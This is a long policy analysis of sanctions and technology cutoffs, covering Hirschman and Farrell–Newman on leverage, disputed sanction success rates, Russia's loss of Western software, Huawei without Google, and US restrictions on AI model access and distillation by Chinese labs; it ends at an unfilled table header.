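Punishment is the easiest aim of sanctions to declare a success. In *Economic Statecraft* (1985), David Baldwin argued that harming a target for its defiance is already a partial success. Robert Pape objected in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) that sanctions cannot fail by this standard. His objection seems right if the question is whether targets give way. But a government may also punish one country to warn others, and there is some evidence that this works. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) cites a statistical study which found that sanctions on parties to armed conflicts modestly deterred both the targets and similar countries from starting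 new conflicts over the next five years.

### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) is the classic account of how trade gives one state power over another. It describes an "influence effect". As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains it, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Leverage therefore comes from the difference between the two sides' losses, and the volume of trade is a poor guide to it. Two countries that trade a great deal have little leverage over each other if both could find new partners within a week.

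*When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) reports that economists Ernest Liu and David Yang measured how much pressure countries could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than one would expect from the size of its economy.

AI services create the lopsided dependence that Hirschman described. A provider with a million customers is barely affected by losing one, while that customer may have built its whole operation around that provider.

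While Hirschman studied pairs of countries, Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks in which a few members, the hubs, have far more connections than the rest. Hubs tend to grow because newcomers want to join where everyone else already is. SWIFT, the payment-messaging company, served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that built it did not mean to create an instrument of foreign policy. But a state with legal power over a hub can cut others off from the network or watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call these the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, and they correspond to Chavez's kill switch and long arm.

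To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that the United States had both for finance but not for the internet, where it could collect data from its companies but had no suitable institutions for making them cut other countries off. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic looks like an attempt to fill that gap with export-control law.

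Political scientists disagree about how long such power lasts. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the older theory of interdependence, expected several competing hubs to emerge and the gaps between countries to narrow. Farrell and Newman answered that the big networks had become more centralised, but conceded that a market such as oil has too many sellers for anyone to control it from a single point. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage "over others in a contained system". Because the system must be contained, the advantage lasts only while the others cannot leave it.

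AI falls between SWIFT and oil in how much leverage a cutoff gives. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the chokepoint idea to frontier models, but they point out that the hub is a handful of products and the clouds that run them. That makes AI easier to leave than SWIFT. A bank cannot usefully abandon SWIFT unless the banks it deals with move too, while a hospital can change its AI model on its own. The obstacles for the hospital are the lack of an equally good model and the work of testing and installing a new one. A rival developer can remove the first obstacle in a few months.

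### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They studied 174 cases of economic sanctions between 1914 and 2000, which they split into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. A partial result to which sanctions made a modest contribution therefore counts as a success (3 × 3), while a complete victory in which they played a minor part does not (4 × 2).

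By this rule, 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 percent, were successes. Success rates varied widely with the demand. Modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51 percent of the time. Attempts to change a regime, weaken an army or force another major policy change succeeded in about 30 percent of cases, and attempts to stop a minor military adventure succeeded in 21 percent.

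Pape re-examined the 40 successes in the 1990 edition of the same study, which had 115 cases, and accepted five. That cuts the success rate from 34 percent to just over 4 percent. He accepted a case only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no other, more credible reason to concede. He attributed 18 of the claimed successes to force. One was India's 1948 sanctions against the princely state of Hyderabad, which Indian troops conquered in four days. In another eight cases the target made no real concession, six were trade disputes, and three could not be determined either way.

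Some of Pape's other decisions are more debatable. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 under American economic pressure, which usually gets much of the credit. Pape instead credits a Soviet nuclear threat, citing evidence that the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared a general nuclear war. He also re-examined only the claimed successes, so his review could lower the success rate but not raise it.

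Elliott defended the original count, and the title of the reply, *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*, suggests that the two sides remained far apart. The newer Global Sanctions Database records more success than either side did. The New York Times (2022) reported that its researchers concluded senders had achieved about half of their stated goals at least partly and 35 percent completely. The researchers relied on governments and bodies such as the United Nations to say whether a goal had been met, and governments have some interest in saying that their policies worked. Two of the researchers warned that such judgements are partly subjective.

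The counts differ mainly because the researchers answered different questions. Pape asked what sanctions achieve on their own, so he excluded any case that force had decided. Hufbauer and his colleagues asked whether sanctions help, and they argued that a country can hardly send in troops while still trading with the enemy. Pape's question is the relevant one for deciding whether an AI cutoff would be enough by itself, though his count is probably too low. None of the counts has a separate figure for the withdrawal of a digital service, so they are at best a rough starting point.

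### Threats, friends and enemies

All three counts may miss the occasions when pressure works best. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasoned that a target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should do so as soon as it faces a believable threat. Governments then end up imposing sanctions mostly on stubborn targets, so the poor record of imposed sanctions understates the power of the threat. Drezner found strong support for this in data on sanctions with economic or regulatory goals.

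Pape excludes those disputes because, in his view, a government arguing about trade picks whichever option makes it richer. The two findings are therefore compatible. Threats seem to work well in disputes over money or rules, while sanctions work badly in disputes over territory or a government's survival. A demand that a company test its software differently belongs in the first group, and a demand that a country end a war belongs in the second.

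OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at officials' request may be an example of Drezner's hidden successes. Nobody lost a service they had been using, so a list of AI cutoffs would not include it.

Friendly countries also give way to sanctions more often than hostile ones. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 46 percent of the time when prior relations had been cordial, 33 percent when they had been neutral and 19 percent when they had been hostile. In seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, the sanctioning side also used or threatened force. When the demands were modest, however, neutral countries conceded more often (68 percent) than friendly ones (50 percent). After controlling for other factors, Hufbauer and colleagues found only modest support for the importance of good relations.

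Allies yield to economic pressure more readily than enemies do, partly because they have more trade and aid to lose. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) offers a further reason, modelling both sides as thinking about their future disputes as well as the present one. A target that expects many more disputes fears that giving in now will leave it weaker in the next one, so it holds out even when doing so causes it serious harm. An ally has less reason to worry about that. The paradox is that governments are keenest to use economic pressure on enemies, who are the least likely to yield to it.

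Allies are also the most able to escape this kind of pressure. Farrell and Newman argue that overuse of American network power would do the most damage if it drove away the Europeans, who already control some hubs and could plausibly build others. Satellite navigation is a precedent. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe still built its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski take this as a warning that the mere possibility of denial can lead allies to build their own alternatives.

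### The arithmetic of a cutoff

A simple model ties these findings together. The cost of a cutoff to a customer is the daily loss, *D*, times the number of days, *T*, until a replacement works:

*L* = *D* × *T*

In an invented example, a parcel company plans its delivery routes with a hosted AI model. Without the model it would lose 200,000 euros a day, and it would need 30 days to get a replacement running, so a cutoff would cost it 6 million euros. That is the most it should give up to avoid a cutoff. If somebody demands a concession that would cost 2 million, the company does better to concede, provided that it believes the threat and expects no further demands. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the other side will carry out the threat, its expected loss from refusing is 1.5 million, so it should refuse.

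The company can also pay for a standby system in advance. If *q* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, *L′* the loss that would remain with the standby in place and *h* the yearly price, hedging pays when

*q* × (*L* − *L′*) > *h*.

Suppose *q*, the chance of a cutoff in a given year, is 5 percent. Without a standby, a cutoff would cost 6 million euros, so the expected loss is 300,000 a year. A standby costing 250,000 a year would shorten the outage to 3 days and reduce the loss to 600,000. It would therefore save 5.4 million in a cutoff, or an average of 270,000 a year, which is 20,000 more than it costs.

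The purchase reduces the other side's leverage far more than its small profit suggests. The largest loss anyone can now threaten the company with is 600,000 euros, 90 percent less than before, so the company can easily refuse the demand for 2 million.

The decision also depends on *q*, the yearly chance of a cutoff. The standby breaks even when *q* is about 4.6 percent. A company that puts the risk at 2 percent expects the standby to save only 108,000 euros a year and won't buy it. Leverage is therefore greatest over customers who think they will never be cut off. This may be part of the reason allies concede more than enemies do, since an enemy that expects trouble will have hedged already. Each cutoff also makes customers take the risk more seriously, so leverage that looks enormous before its first use can shrink quickly afterwards.

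*T* matters as much as *D*, and it shrinks during the dispute. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4. They suggest that one reason is that time lets a target find other suppliers, although stubborn targets also prolong disputes. They advise governments to impose the full measure at once. In the example, suppose the provider first slows the service for 20 days, costing the company 20,000 euros a day, and only then switches it off. If the company starts work on a replacement on the first day, it faces only 10 days of full loss. The total comes to 2.4 million euros instead of 6 million, so the gradual approach gives up more than half of the leverage.

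### What the arithmetic leaves out

The provider loses money too. If it earns 5,000 euros of profit a day from the parcel company, a 30-day cutoff costs it only 150,000 euros, which makes the threat look cheap. But if the company never comes back, the provider loses about 7.3 million euros over four years, more than the cutoff cost its customer. Under a legal order, the provider bears this loss, not the government, so officials have reason to underrate it. They may come under pressure later if enough providers complain.

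Both sides can also be overconfident about *T*. A company that has never tested its standby may find that it takes 15 days to start working. The standby would then save an expected 150,000 euros a year, less than the 250,000 it costs. Officials can also believe that a target is helpless when it could switch in an afternoon. Experts can be overconfident too. In December 1990 Elliott, Hufbauer and Schott explained in the *Washington Post* why sanctions would work on Iraq, which had occupied Kuwait. Hufbauer and Schott told Congress that one to two years would probably be enough. An American-led coalition went to war the next month, so their prediction was never tested.

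Money is a poor measure of what some targets care about. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost their targets more on average than failed ones, 3.3 percent of national output against 1.6 percent. But they left the UN sanctions on Iraq out of those averages because the losses were so extreme, and they doubt that economic damage reliably produces political change. Pape gives two reasons why a government may hold out long after giving in would cost it less. Nationalism makes people willing to endure a great deal rather than obey foreigners, and rulers can often shift the hardship onto groups that don't support them. A company with shareholders is much closer to the calculating customer in the model, which is one reason to expect cutoffs to coerce firms more easily than states.

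The model fits hospitals worst. A patient may die in the first hours of a cutoff even if the emergency department loses little money, so average yearly loss is the wrong basis for deciding whether to keep a backup. The severity of the harm doesn't translate into leverage either, because a government that threatened to switch off a hospital's AI would have to be willing to answer for the deaths, and a target that doubts this may refuse to give in.

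## How much did losing Western software hurt Russia and Huawei?

Russian companies are the largest group of customers to have lost business software in a political dispute. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, up to 90 percent of corporate and state customers there used Microsoft products, according to The Record's *Russians will no longer be able to access Microsoft cloud services*. Most large Russian companies ran their accounts, orders and stock on Western enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, mainly from the German company SAP. The Chinese phone maker Huawei lost a narrower range of software in 2019, when Google stopped supplying its apps for new Huawei phones.

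### From voluntary exits to legal bans

On 2 March 2022 the American database company Oracle said it had suspended all operations in Russia, about three hours after Ukraine's digital minister appealed to Oracle and SAP on Twitter. SAP paused its sales later that day (Dave and Dang, 2022, *Oracle suspends operations in Russia, SAP pauses sales*). Microsoft stopped new sales on 4 March. The law did not yet require all of this, and SAP wrote in April that it had "gone beyond sanctions" by halting sales and closing its Russian cloud.

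The bans came later. By the end of 2022 the EU had prohibited IT consultancy for Russian companies, which includes writing, installing and maintaining software. The European Commission applies this even to EU citizens employed by Russian companies. In December 2023 the EU extended the bans to software for managing a business and for design and manufacturing. According to the European Commission's *Software* (2024), the 2023 ban covers downloads and updates, and vendors had until 20 March 2024 to wind up existing contracts.

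Microsoft and Amazon warned Russian customers by letter shortly before the deadline. Microsoft's letter said that customers would also lose "any data stored in" its services, according to Data Center Dynamics. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that Microsoft began disconnecting companies only on 18 July, after the deadline, and did so product by product, without disconnecting individual users. Corporate customers therefore had seven months between the ban and the loss of service.

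The United States acted last, in September 2024. The Treasury's measure, OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024), covers IT consultancy, plus support and cloud services for the same two types of software.

Both sets of rules have gaps. A European vendor can keep supplying a multinational customer that has a Russian affiliate, unless it suspects that the software is mainly for use in Russia. EU countries can permit IT consultancy for groups that promote democracy or human rights in Russia. The American ban exempts Russian companies that Americans own or control, and software that the Commerce Department allows to be exported.

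### Software that stopped and software that ran on

SAP sold both cloud and installed software in Russia, so its customers help show how losing one differed from losing the other. When it began closing its cloud, it let customers who were not under sanctions choose to have their data deleted, sent to them, or moved to a data centre abroad. It would not renew the contracts of those who moved. SAP (2022) reported in October that it had shut its Russian data centre. In February 2024 it gave the remaining cloud customers six weeks to collect their data before access ended, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *SAP software developer stops access to services for Russian customers* (2024).

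SAP acknowledged that customers with its software on their own machines could keep using it, and most did. SAPLAND, a Russian portal for SAP users, surveyed more than 400 people at such companies between August and October 2025 for its *Study of the Prospects for SAP Systems in Russian Companies* (2025). It found that 58 percent of respondents' companies still used all or most of their SAP systems, 27 percent had kept some and replaced others, and 11 percent had replaced everything or were doing so. It also found that 86 percent were adding functions to their SAP systems.

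The survey probably overstates loyalty to SAP. SAPLAND recruited respondents through its own mailing list and Telegram channel, which are unlikely to reach companies that had already dropped SAP, and three quarters of the respondents were specialists whose jobs depend on the software. Even so, installed SAP systems clearly still work, since they support new development more than three years after SAP left Russia.

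Companies that had to manage without their software vendors could often solve technical problems, but at a rising cost and with growing dependence on a few experts, according to interviews in *The Russian ERP Market* (Kim, Smirnov and Dzhibilova, 2026), a review for the consultancy Axenix. Many systems contain poorly documented modifications, and each change in Russian law has to be built on top of them. The review concludes that an old system usually stops being worth keeping when maintenance costs more than a planned replacement would, and seldom because of a sudden failure.

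Oracle's exit was the hardest on customers. The head of a Russian industry association told Forbes that Microsoft had given people time to copy their data, while Oracle had left more abruptly and customers had lost licences they had already paid for. Distributors and customers then sued one another over the payments. Oracle's *Update for Russian and Belarusian companies, subsidiaries, and partners* rules out even indirect help, such as moving a subscription to another country or using an outside firm for support. In litigation over SAP's exit, a Moscow court awarded a Russian consulting firm damages from an SAP subsidiary for cancelled cloud contracts, according to Leave Russia, a project that tracks foreign companies' exits.

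### How much Russian software took over

Russian software replaced foreign products most in fields where Russia already had strong companies. Kurbatova (2024), an analyst at Alfa-Bank, estimated in *Prospects for Import Substitution in the Russian IT Sector under Sanctions Pressure* that Russian products had reached up to 80 percent of the market in information security, where firms such as Kaspersky work, but only 25 to 35 percent in mobile operating systems and process management tools. Late in 2024, Meduza (2024), an independent Russian news outlet, reported that more than half of the Russian substitutes were worse than the foreign originals and needed extensive work, and that many critical tasks had no Russian program at all.

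Naumen, a Russian software vendor, later surveyed more than 80 managers in finance, industry, government and other sectors, and found that over 70 percent of the companies still used foreign software. Asked why they had not switched, 32 percent of respondents said that no Russian equivalent existed, 16 percent found the alternatives too expensive, and 12 percent were waiting for the foreign vendors to come back. *No equivalent* (Tunik-Fryz, 2026) presents the continued use of foreign software as proof that Russian firms cannot give it up, but the reasons respondents gave are more mixed. The sample is also small, and Naumen sells the kind of product it asked about.

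ERP systems are especially hard to replace because a company's other software is connected to them. Kim and colleagues heard repeatedly that moving the data and rebuilding these connections was harder than installing the new system. Companies have also grown less optimistic about switching. In 2022, 40 percent of SAPLAND's respondents thought their company might replace SAP within one to three years, and only 5 percent expected to keep it for more than ten. By 2025, 22 percent expected to keep it for more than ten years. SAPLAND suggests that companies discovered the difficulties when they tried to migrate. Asked whether a large company could move its SAP core to a Russian platform today, 57 percent said no, and another 28 percent said it could but would lose quality.

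Russia has spent heavily to speed this up. The Moscow Times (2025) quotes a deputy prime minister's figures of 521.9 billion roubles for developing Russian IT products in 2022 and 300 billion in 2023, about 5 and 3 billion dollars at the exchange rate of early 2025. A good part of the sector's growth since then has come from higher prices. Re: Russia's *The Boom Has Gone to Prices* (2025) puts IT sales growth at 25 percent a year in roubles. bne IntelliNews' *No rosy prospects for Russia's IT sector in 2025* cites official statistics showing average growth of 7.5 percent a year in 2022 and 2023, down from 13.5 percent in 2019 to 2021. If 7.5 percent is the real growth rate, prices rose by roughly 16 percent a year (1.25 ÷ 1.075 ≈ 1.16). This is only a rough estimate because the periods do not match exactly, but customers with fewer vendors to choose from were evidently paying more for much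 the same software.

From 2025 the government also forbade a number of state agencies and companies to use any foreign software, while large banks asked for until 2027 to rebuild their systems. The Russian government and the EU both wanted Russian companies to stop using Western software, but the companies were trying to keep it.

Many Russian organisations kept using Western software without a licence or bought it through intermediaries. Computer Weekly's *Russia ready for complete switch to domestic IT infrastructure* described a boom in pirated software while Western suppliers were still leaving. The Record reported that state agencies and big corporations were buying banned technology through intermediaries abroad, and that network equipment from Cisco, an American company that had left Russia, was still arriving through resellers in Asia and Turkey. Neither outlet gives figures for the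 volume, and nobody involved has a reason to publish them. The head of a Russian IT firm told the newspaper that reported the Naumen story that companies would keep putting off the switch as long as using foreign software went unpunished.

### What the loss did to industry and banks

Two studies by economists at Russia's Higher School of Economics come closest to measuring what foreign software was worth to Russian companies, but both use data from before Western vendors left. *Evaluation of losses in the efficiency for Russian companies* (Naidenova and Teplykh, 2023) used 15 years of data on 6,000 companies, up to 2021, and estimated that output depended about equally, on average, on foreign and Russian digital products. Each additional foreign product brought less benefit than the one before, while the benefit of Russian products grew in proportion to their use. A company that lost one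 Western program out of ten would therefore suffer much less than a company that lost its only one. Naidenova and Teplykh expected the Russian economy to keep its efficiency in the short run but saw a threat to its long-term development.

Naidenova and Smirnov (2025), in *ERP systems and operational efficiency*, matched large manufacturers that installed an ERP system between 2007 and 2021 with similar companies that had not, and compared how efficiently the two groups turned inputs into output. Companies that bought a foreign system gained more than those that bought a Russian one. But the gain faded after about a year, so having to buy Russian may do moderate harm to any single company. The harm also falls on companies that need a new system, since one already running SAP keeps most of what it paid for.

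For banks, the evidence is mostly of delay. According to The Record, Russian vendors had nothing comparable to what SAP and Oracle offered the banks. The request for an extension to 2027 confirms that replacement was slow, but also that the banks expected to keep their old systems working for another three years. A Russian lawyer predicted that the ban on design software would slow the construction industry's move to digital methods.

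The damage to Russia from losing Western software since 2022 is hard to measure because software was a small part of what the country lost. Western countries banned exports that had made up 36 percent of the value of Russia's imports before the war. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, compared banned imports with other imports, before and after the invasion, and found that the banned ones fell by 55 percent. Their method works for goods because customs officers record each shipment's product type and country of origin, but there is no such record for software updates delivered over the internet.

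A factory that could no longer update its design software had often also lost its supplier of machine tools and spare parts, and perhaps its foreign engineers. Meanwhile, wartime orders from the state raised output. It is therefore almost impossible to tell from the change in a factory's output between 2021 and 2024 how much losing the updates mattered. The best comparison would be between companies that had rented a Western system in the cloud and similar companies that had installed the same system themselves, since both faced the same war and trade bans. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

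### Denial and coercion in the Russian case

Officials described the software bans as a way to deny Russia capabilities. The European Commission (2023) said the aim was "to further hamper Russia's capacities in its industrial sector", and its later guidance refers to depriving Russian customers of the latest software. OFAC named a narrower target, the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT systems.

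By the Commission's standard, the bans partly succeeded. Russian companies lost the main cloud products and official updates, and they pay more for weaker replacements. But they can still run factories and payrolls on Western software, which matters most for output in the short run. It is unclear whether the defence industry suffered more. Arms makers are unlikely to describe their software problems to a survey, and the state has every reason to give them priority for any software that intermediaries can obtain.

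The cutoff hardly followed Hufbauer and his colleagues' advice to impose sanctions at full strength from the start. Vendors stopped selling in March 2022, the EU banned the products 21 months later, and the cloud services were shut off seven months after that. A company that took the first announcement seriously had more than two years to prepare.

The withdrawal of Western software had no visible coercive effect on Russia. SAP wrote in 2022 that coordinated sanctions were the best way to end the war, and Russia was still fighting in January 2026. Few people can have expected otherwise, since sanctions alone rarely stop wars. The losses also fell on companies with little say over the war, and a vendor that had left for good had nothing more to threaten them with. The software bans may have added a little to the total pressure that will matter in a settlement, but nobody could show this, because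 the Russian government faces all the sanctions at once.

### Huawei without Google

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars companies from supplying American technology to listed organisations without a licence. Google then stopped licensing its apps, including Maps, Gmail and the Play Store, for new Huawei phones. Most Android users outside China get their other apps from the Play Store. Phones that people already owned kept working with Google. Huawei could also keep using the core of Android, because Google publishes it as open-source software that anyone may copy.

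The order hurt Huawei's phone sales only where customers depended on Google's services. Abroad, few buyers wanted a new phone without the Play Store, and sales fell steeply. In China, the government had blocked Google's services for years and people used local app stores, so losing Google made no difference to buyers there. Huawei's sales in China rose in the year after the order.

The comparison is this clean for only a little over a year of sales. In 2020 the US government also stopped foreign factories that use American equipment from making Huawei's advanced chips, which damaged the company everywhere. Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor, at the end of that year. By the last quarter of 2022, Huawei had only 9 percent of Chinese smartphone shipments, according to Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm. The loss of Google cannot explain that fall, because Google had never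 mattered in China.

Chips also explain the recovery. Huawei's share was back at 17 percent a year later, and early in 2024 its shipments grew by more than 60 percent as more of its phones ran on chips it had designed itself. Its share slipped to 14 percent at the end of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 Huawei led the Chinese market with 23 percent, which Counterpoint Research (2026) called its highest share since late 2020. In the third quarter it was still ahead of Apple, by 21 percent to 19.

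Huawei's substitute for Google's software took longer to mature. The company launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019. At first it could run Android apps, so customers gave up little by using it. A newer version, HarmonyOS Next, cannot run them, so developers have to write separate apps for it. Counterpoint Research blamed this for much of Huawei's weakness in the third quarter of 2025. Six years after the cutoff, Huawei was still losing customers in its strongest market because of the lack of apps.

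HarmonyOS has nevertheless overtaken Apple's iOS in China. It had 17 percent of the Chinese smartphone market in the second quarter of 2025, against 16 percent for iOS (Shen, *Huawei's HarmonyOS maintains lead over Apple iOS in China*), and 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (GMT8 Press, 2026). Worldwide, Android had 73 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and iOS had 22 percent, which leaves at most 5 percent for HarmonyOS and all other systems combined. HarmonyOS thus has little following outside China.

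As a way of denying Huawei technology, cutting off Google worked abroad and still does. Huawei was on its way to becoming the world's largest phone maker in 2019, and its engineers have not been able to replace Google's app store with one that Europeans want to use. In China the order denied Huawei nothing, and it gave the company a strong reason to build a system that Google and Apple now have to compete with. The order is harder to judge as coercion, because Washington never said publicly what Huawei would have to do to get Google back. Huawei made no visible concession and put its money into replacements.

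### What carries over to hosted AI models

Most of what helped Russian companies would be missing if a provider cut off an AI model. Those companies coped because the important programs were on their own machines, but customers of a hosted model have no installed copy to use. These customers are in the same position as the companies that rented SAP or Microsoft software in the cloud, about which the least is known. They may also get much less warning than the seven months Microsoft's customers had. Users of Anthropic's Fable lost it within hours.

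Piracy and parallel supply would also help less with hosted AI models. An unlicensed copy of a design program runs for as long as the computer does, and its maker may never learn that it exists. An intermediary who resells access to a hosted model needs a working account with the provider, which sees all the traffic and can close the account if it becomes suspicious. Evasion is still possible, but it takes continued effort.

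AI models should be much quicker to replace than ERP systems, which companies need years to leave because their data, procedures and other programs are built around them. A program that only exchanges text with a model can often move to a comparable one within days or weeks. This advantage may not last, because a company that lets AI agents work directly in its records and ordering systems, and adjusts its procedures to suit them, is creating the same kind of dependence that has kept Russian firms on SAP.

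AI also becomes outdated faster than accounting software. An accounting system from 2021 still works in 2026 if somebody updates it for new tax rules, so the EU's attempt to withhold "the latest software development" had a modest effect. A language model from 2021 is of little use compared with a current one. Even a customer that kept a copy of a model would fall behind its competitors within a year or two, so withholding new versions would do more damage in AI than it did to Russian accounting.

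Huawei's experience suggests that the effect of a cutoff depends most on what alternatives customers already have. Chinese phone buyers had other app stores, while Europeans had none they liked. A similar cutoff of AI services would therefore be a nuisance in a country with strong AI developers of its own, such as China, but a serious loss in a country that has none and that other providers are also barred from serving. Russia is getting closer to a serious loss of this kind, since the EU's ban now covers hosted models.

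## Do bans on using American AI models hold back China and other adversaries?

American AI companies closed their services to China before any government told them to. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, never listed China among the countries it serves, but many Chinese developers built products on its API anyway. In June 2024 it warned them that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Anthropic went further in September 2025. Its notice *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in a country such as China, wherever that company operates. Under this rule, a software firm in Singapore with only Singaporean staff can't use Claude if a Chinese group owns 60 percent of it, but can if the group owns 40 percent.

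Neither company asked Chinese customers for a concession, so these bans deny them access without coercing them. They work only to the extent that the customers cannot find equally good models elsewhere.

### Who can still buy

Google and OpenAI sell to some customers that Anthropic turns away. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) reports that Google allows the use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its protections. The *Financial Times* found that both companies had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military.

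These sales were legal. The Pentagon list limits what the Defense Department may buy, and American export controls on AI do not extend to the foreign subsidiaries of restricted companies. Anthropic's ownership rule therefore has little effect on such a subsidiary, which can buy a comparable model from a competitor.

The rules tightened piecemeal in 2026. In April a White House memorandum described the distillation of American models as a national security problem. In June OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, and the Commerce Department imposed its short-lived licence requirement on Anthropic's two models. In late July the Treasury announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property that could lead to sanctions.

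The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects buyers to keep finding ways around rules that name particular countries and companies, because this happened with spyware. Dozens of countries agreed in 2013 to control spyware exports. Vendors responded by setting up subsidiaries in countries with looser rules, as the Israeli firm QuaDream did to keep selling in Europe. The think tank recommends checking the owners of every reseller and large business customer, and tracking individuals as well as firms. This would close many gaps, but customers with no connection to China would bear most of the cost.

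### How Chinese companies responded

Chinese developers treated the 2024 ban as a sales opportunity. Reuters reported that within days of OpenAI's warning, Baidu, Alibaba and the Beijing laboratory Zhipu were offering OpenAI's Chinese customers free usage and help switching.

Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, has since made American restrictions part of its marketing. It released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the Commerce Department's June order. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the release as the market's response to the order. The order can explain at most the timing and the advertising, because such a model takes far longer than a day to train. In August Z.ai presented the next version, GLM-5.3, as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, the company argued that small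 security teams and open-source developers should have advanced cyber-defence tools too.

Chinese laboratories also kept using American models. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told the US Senate's banking committee in a June 2026 letter that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Alibaba was not allowed to use Claude. No court has examined the evidence, but if the accusation is right, a very large amount of use got past the ban before Anthropic caught it.

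On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the Americans in July, Reuters reported in November in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Laboratories do routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the practice isn't in itself illegal. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors, and the use of fraudulent accounts is hard to defend as an industry norm.

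It is much less clear how much distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, attributed the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3 to good work on data, algorithms and model design, with far fewer resources than the American companies have. Both explanations can be true, because distilled answers are one kind of data.

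### What a ban can buy

A ban can keep an ability from an adversary only until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by *g* months, a ban can delay the adversary by at most *g* months, and leaks shorten that delay. Even a permanent ban keeps the adversary about *g* months behind rather than steadily widening the gap.

How much a delay of *g* months matters depends on how fast the models improve. The evaluation group METR measures this by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, the best closed models can handle tasks that are longer than the open ones' by a factor of

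2^(*g*/*d*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that *g* is 4.4 months and that *d*, for closed models, is 5.5 months. The factor is therefore about 1.74, so a Chinese user limited to open-weight models can hand over a job that would take a person about seven hours, while an American user can hand over one that would take twelve. This is a handicap for longer jobs, but not for a task that takes a person an afternoon.

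Mozilla also finds that open-weight models improve faster, doubling the length of tasks they can complete every 3.9 months. Taken literally, that would let them catch up in under a year, but other measurements give little reason to expect this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put the average overall gap at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

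A ban could also lengthen the gap *g* by depriving Chinese developers of American models' answers to train on. If Washington is right about distillation, this effect may matter more than denying ordinary use. No such effect is visible in the figures so far. The gap was about as wide in late 2026 as before Anthropic tightened its rule, though it might have been narrower without the rule.

American export law already has "foreign availability" provisions, which let the Bureau of Industry and Security relax a control when a comparable item is available from abroad. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the government should apply the same test to AI models, but notes that the provisions deal with one item at a time and are poorly suited to a system that can produce answers on any subject.

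### How wide the gap is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent overall measurement of the gap between open-weight and closed models. It uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and finds, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

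Several organisations have measured the gap in other ways. Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares cyber skills, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for Epoch AI with newer models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2's release date with those of older American models of similar ability.

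| Source and date | What it measured | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
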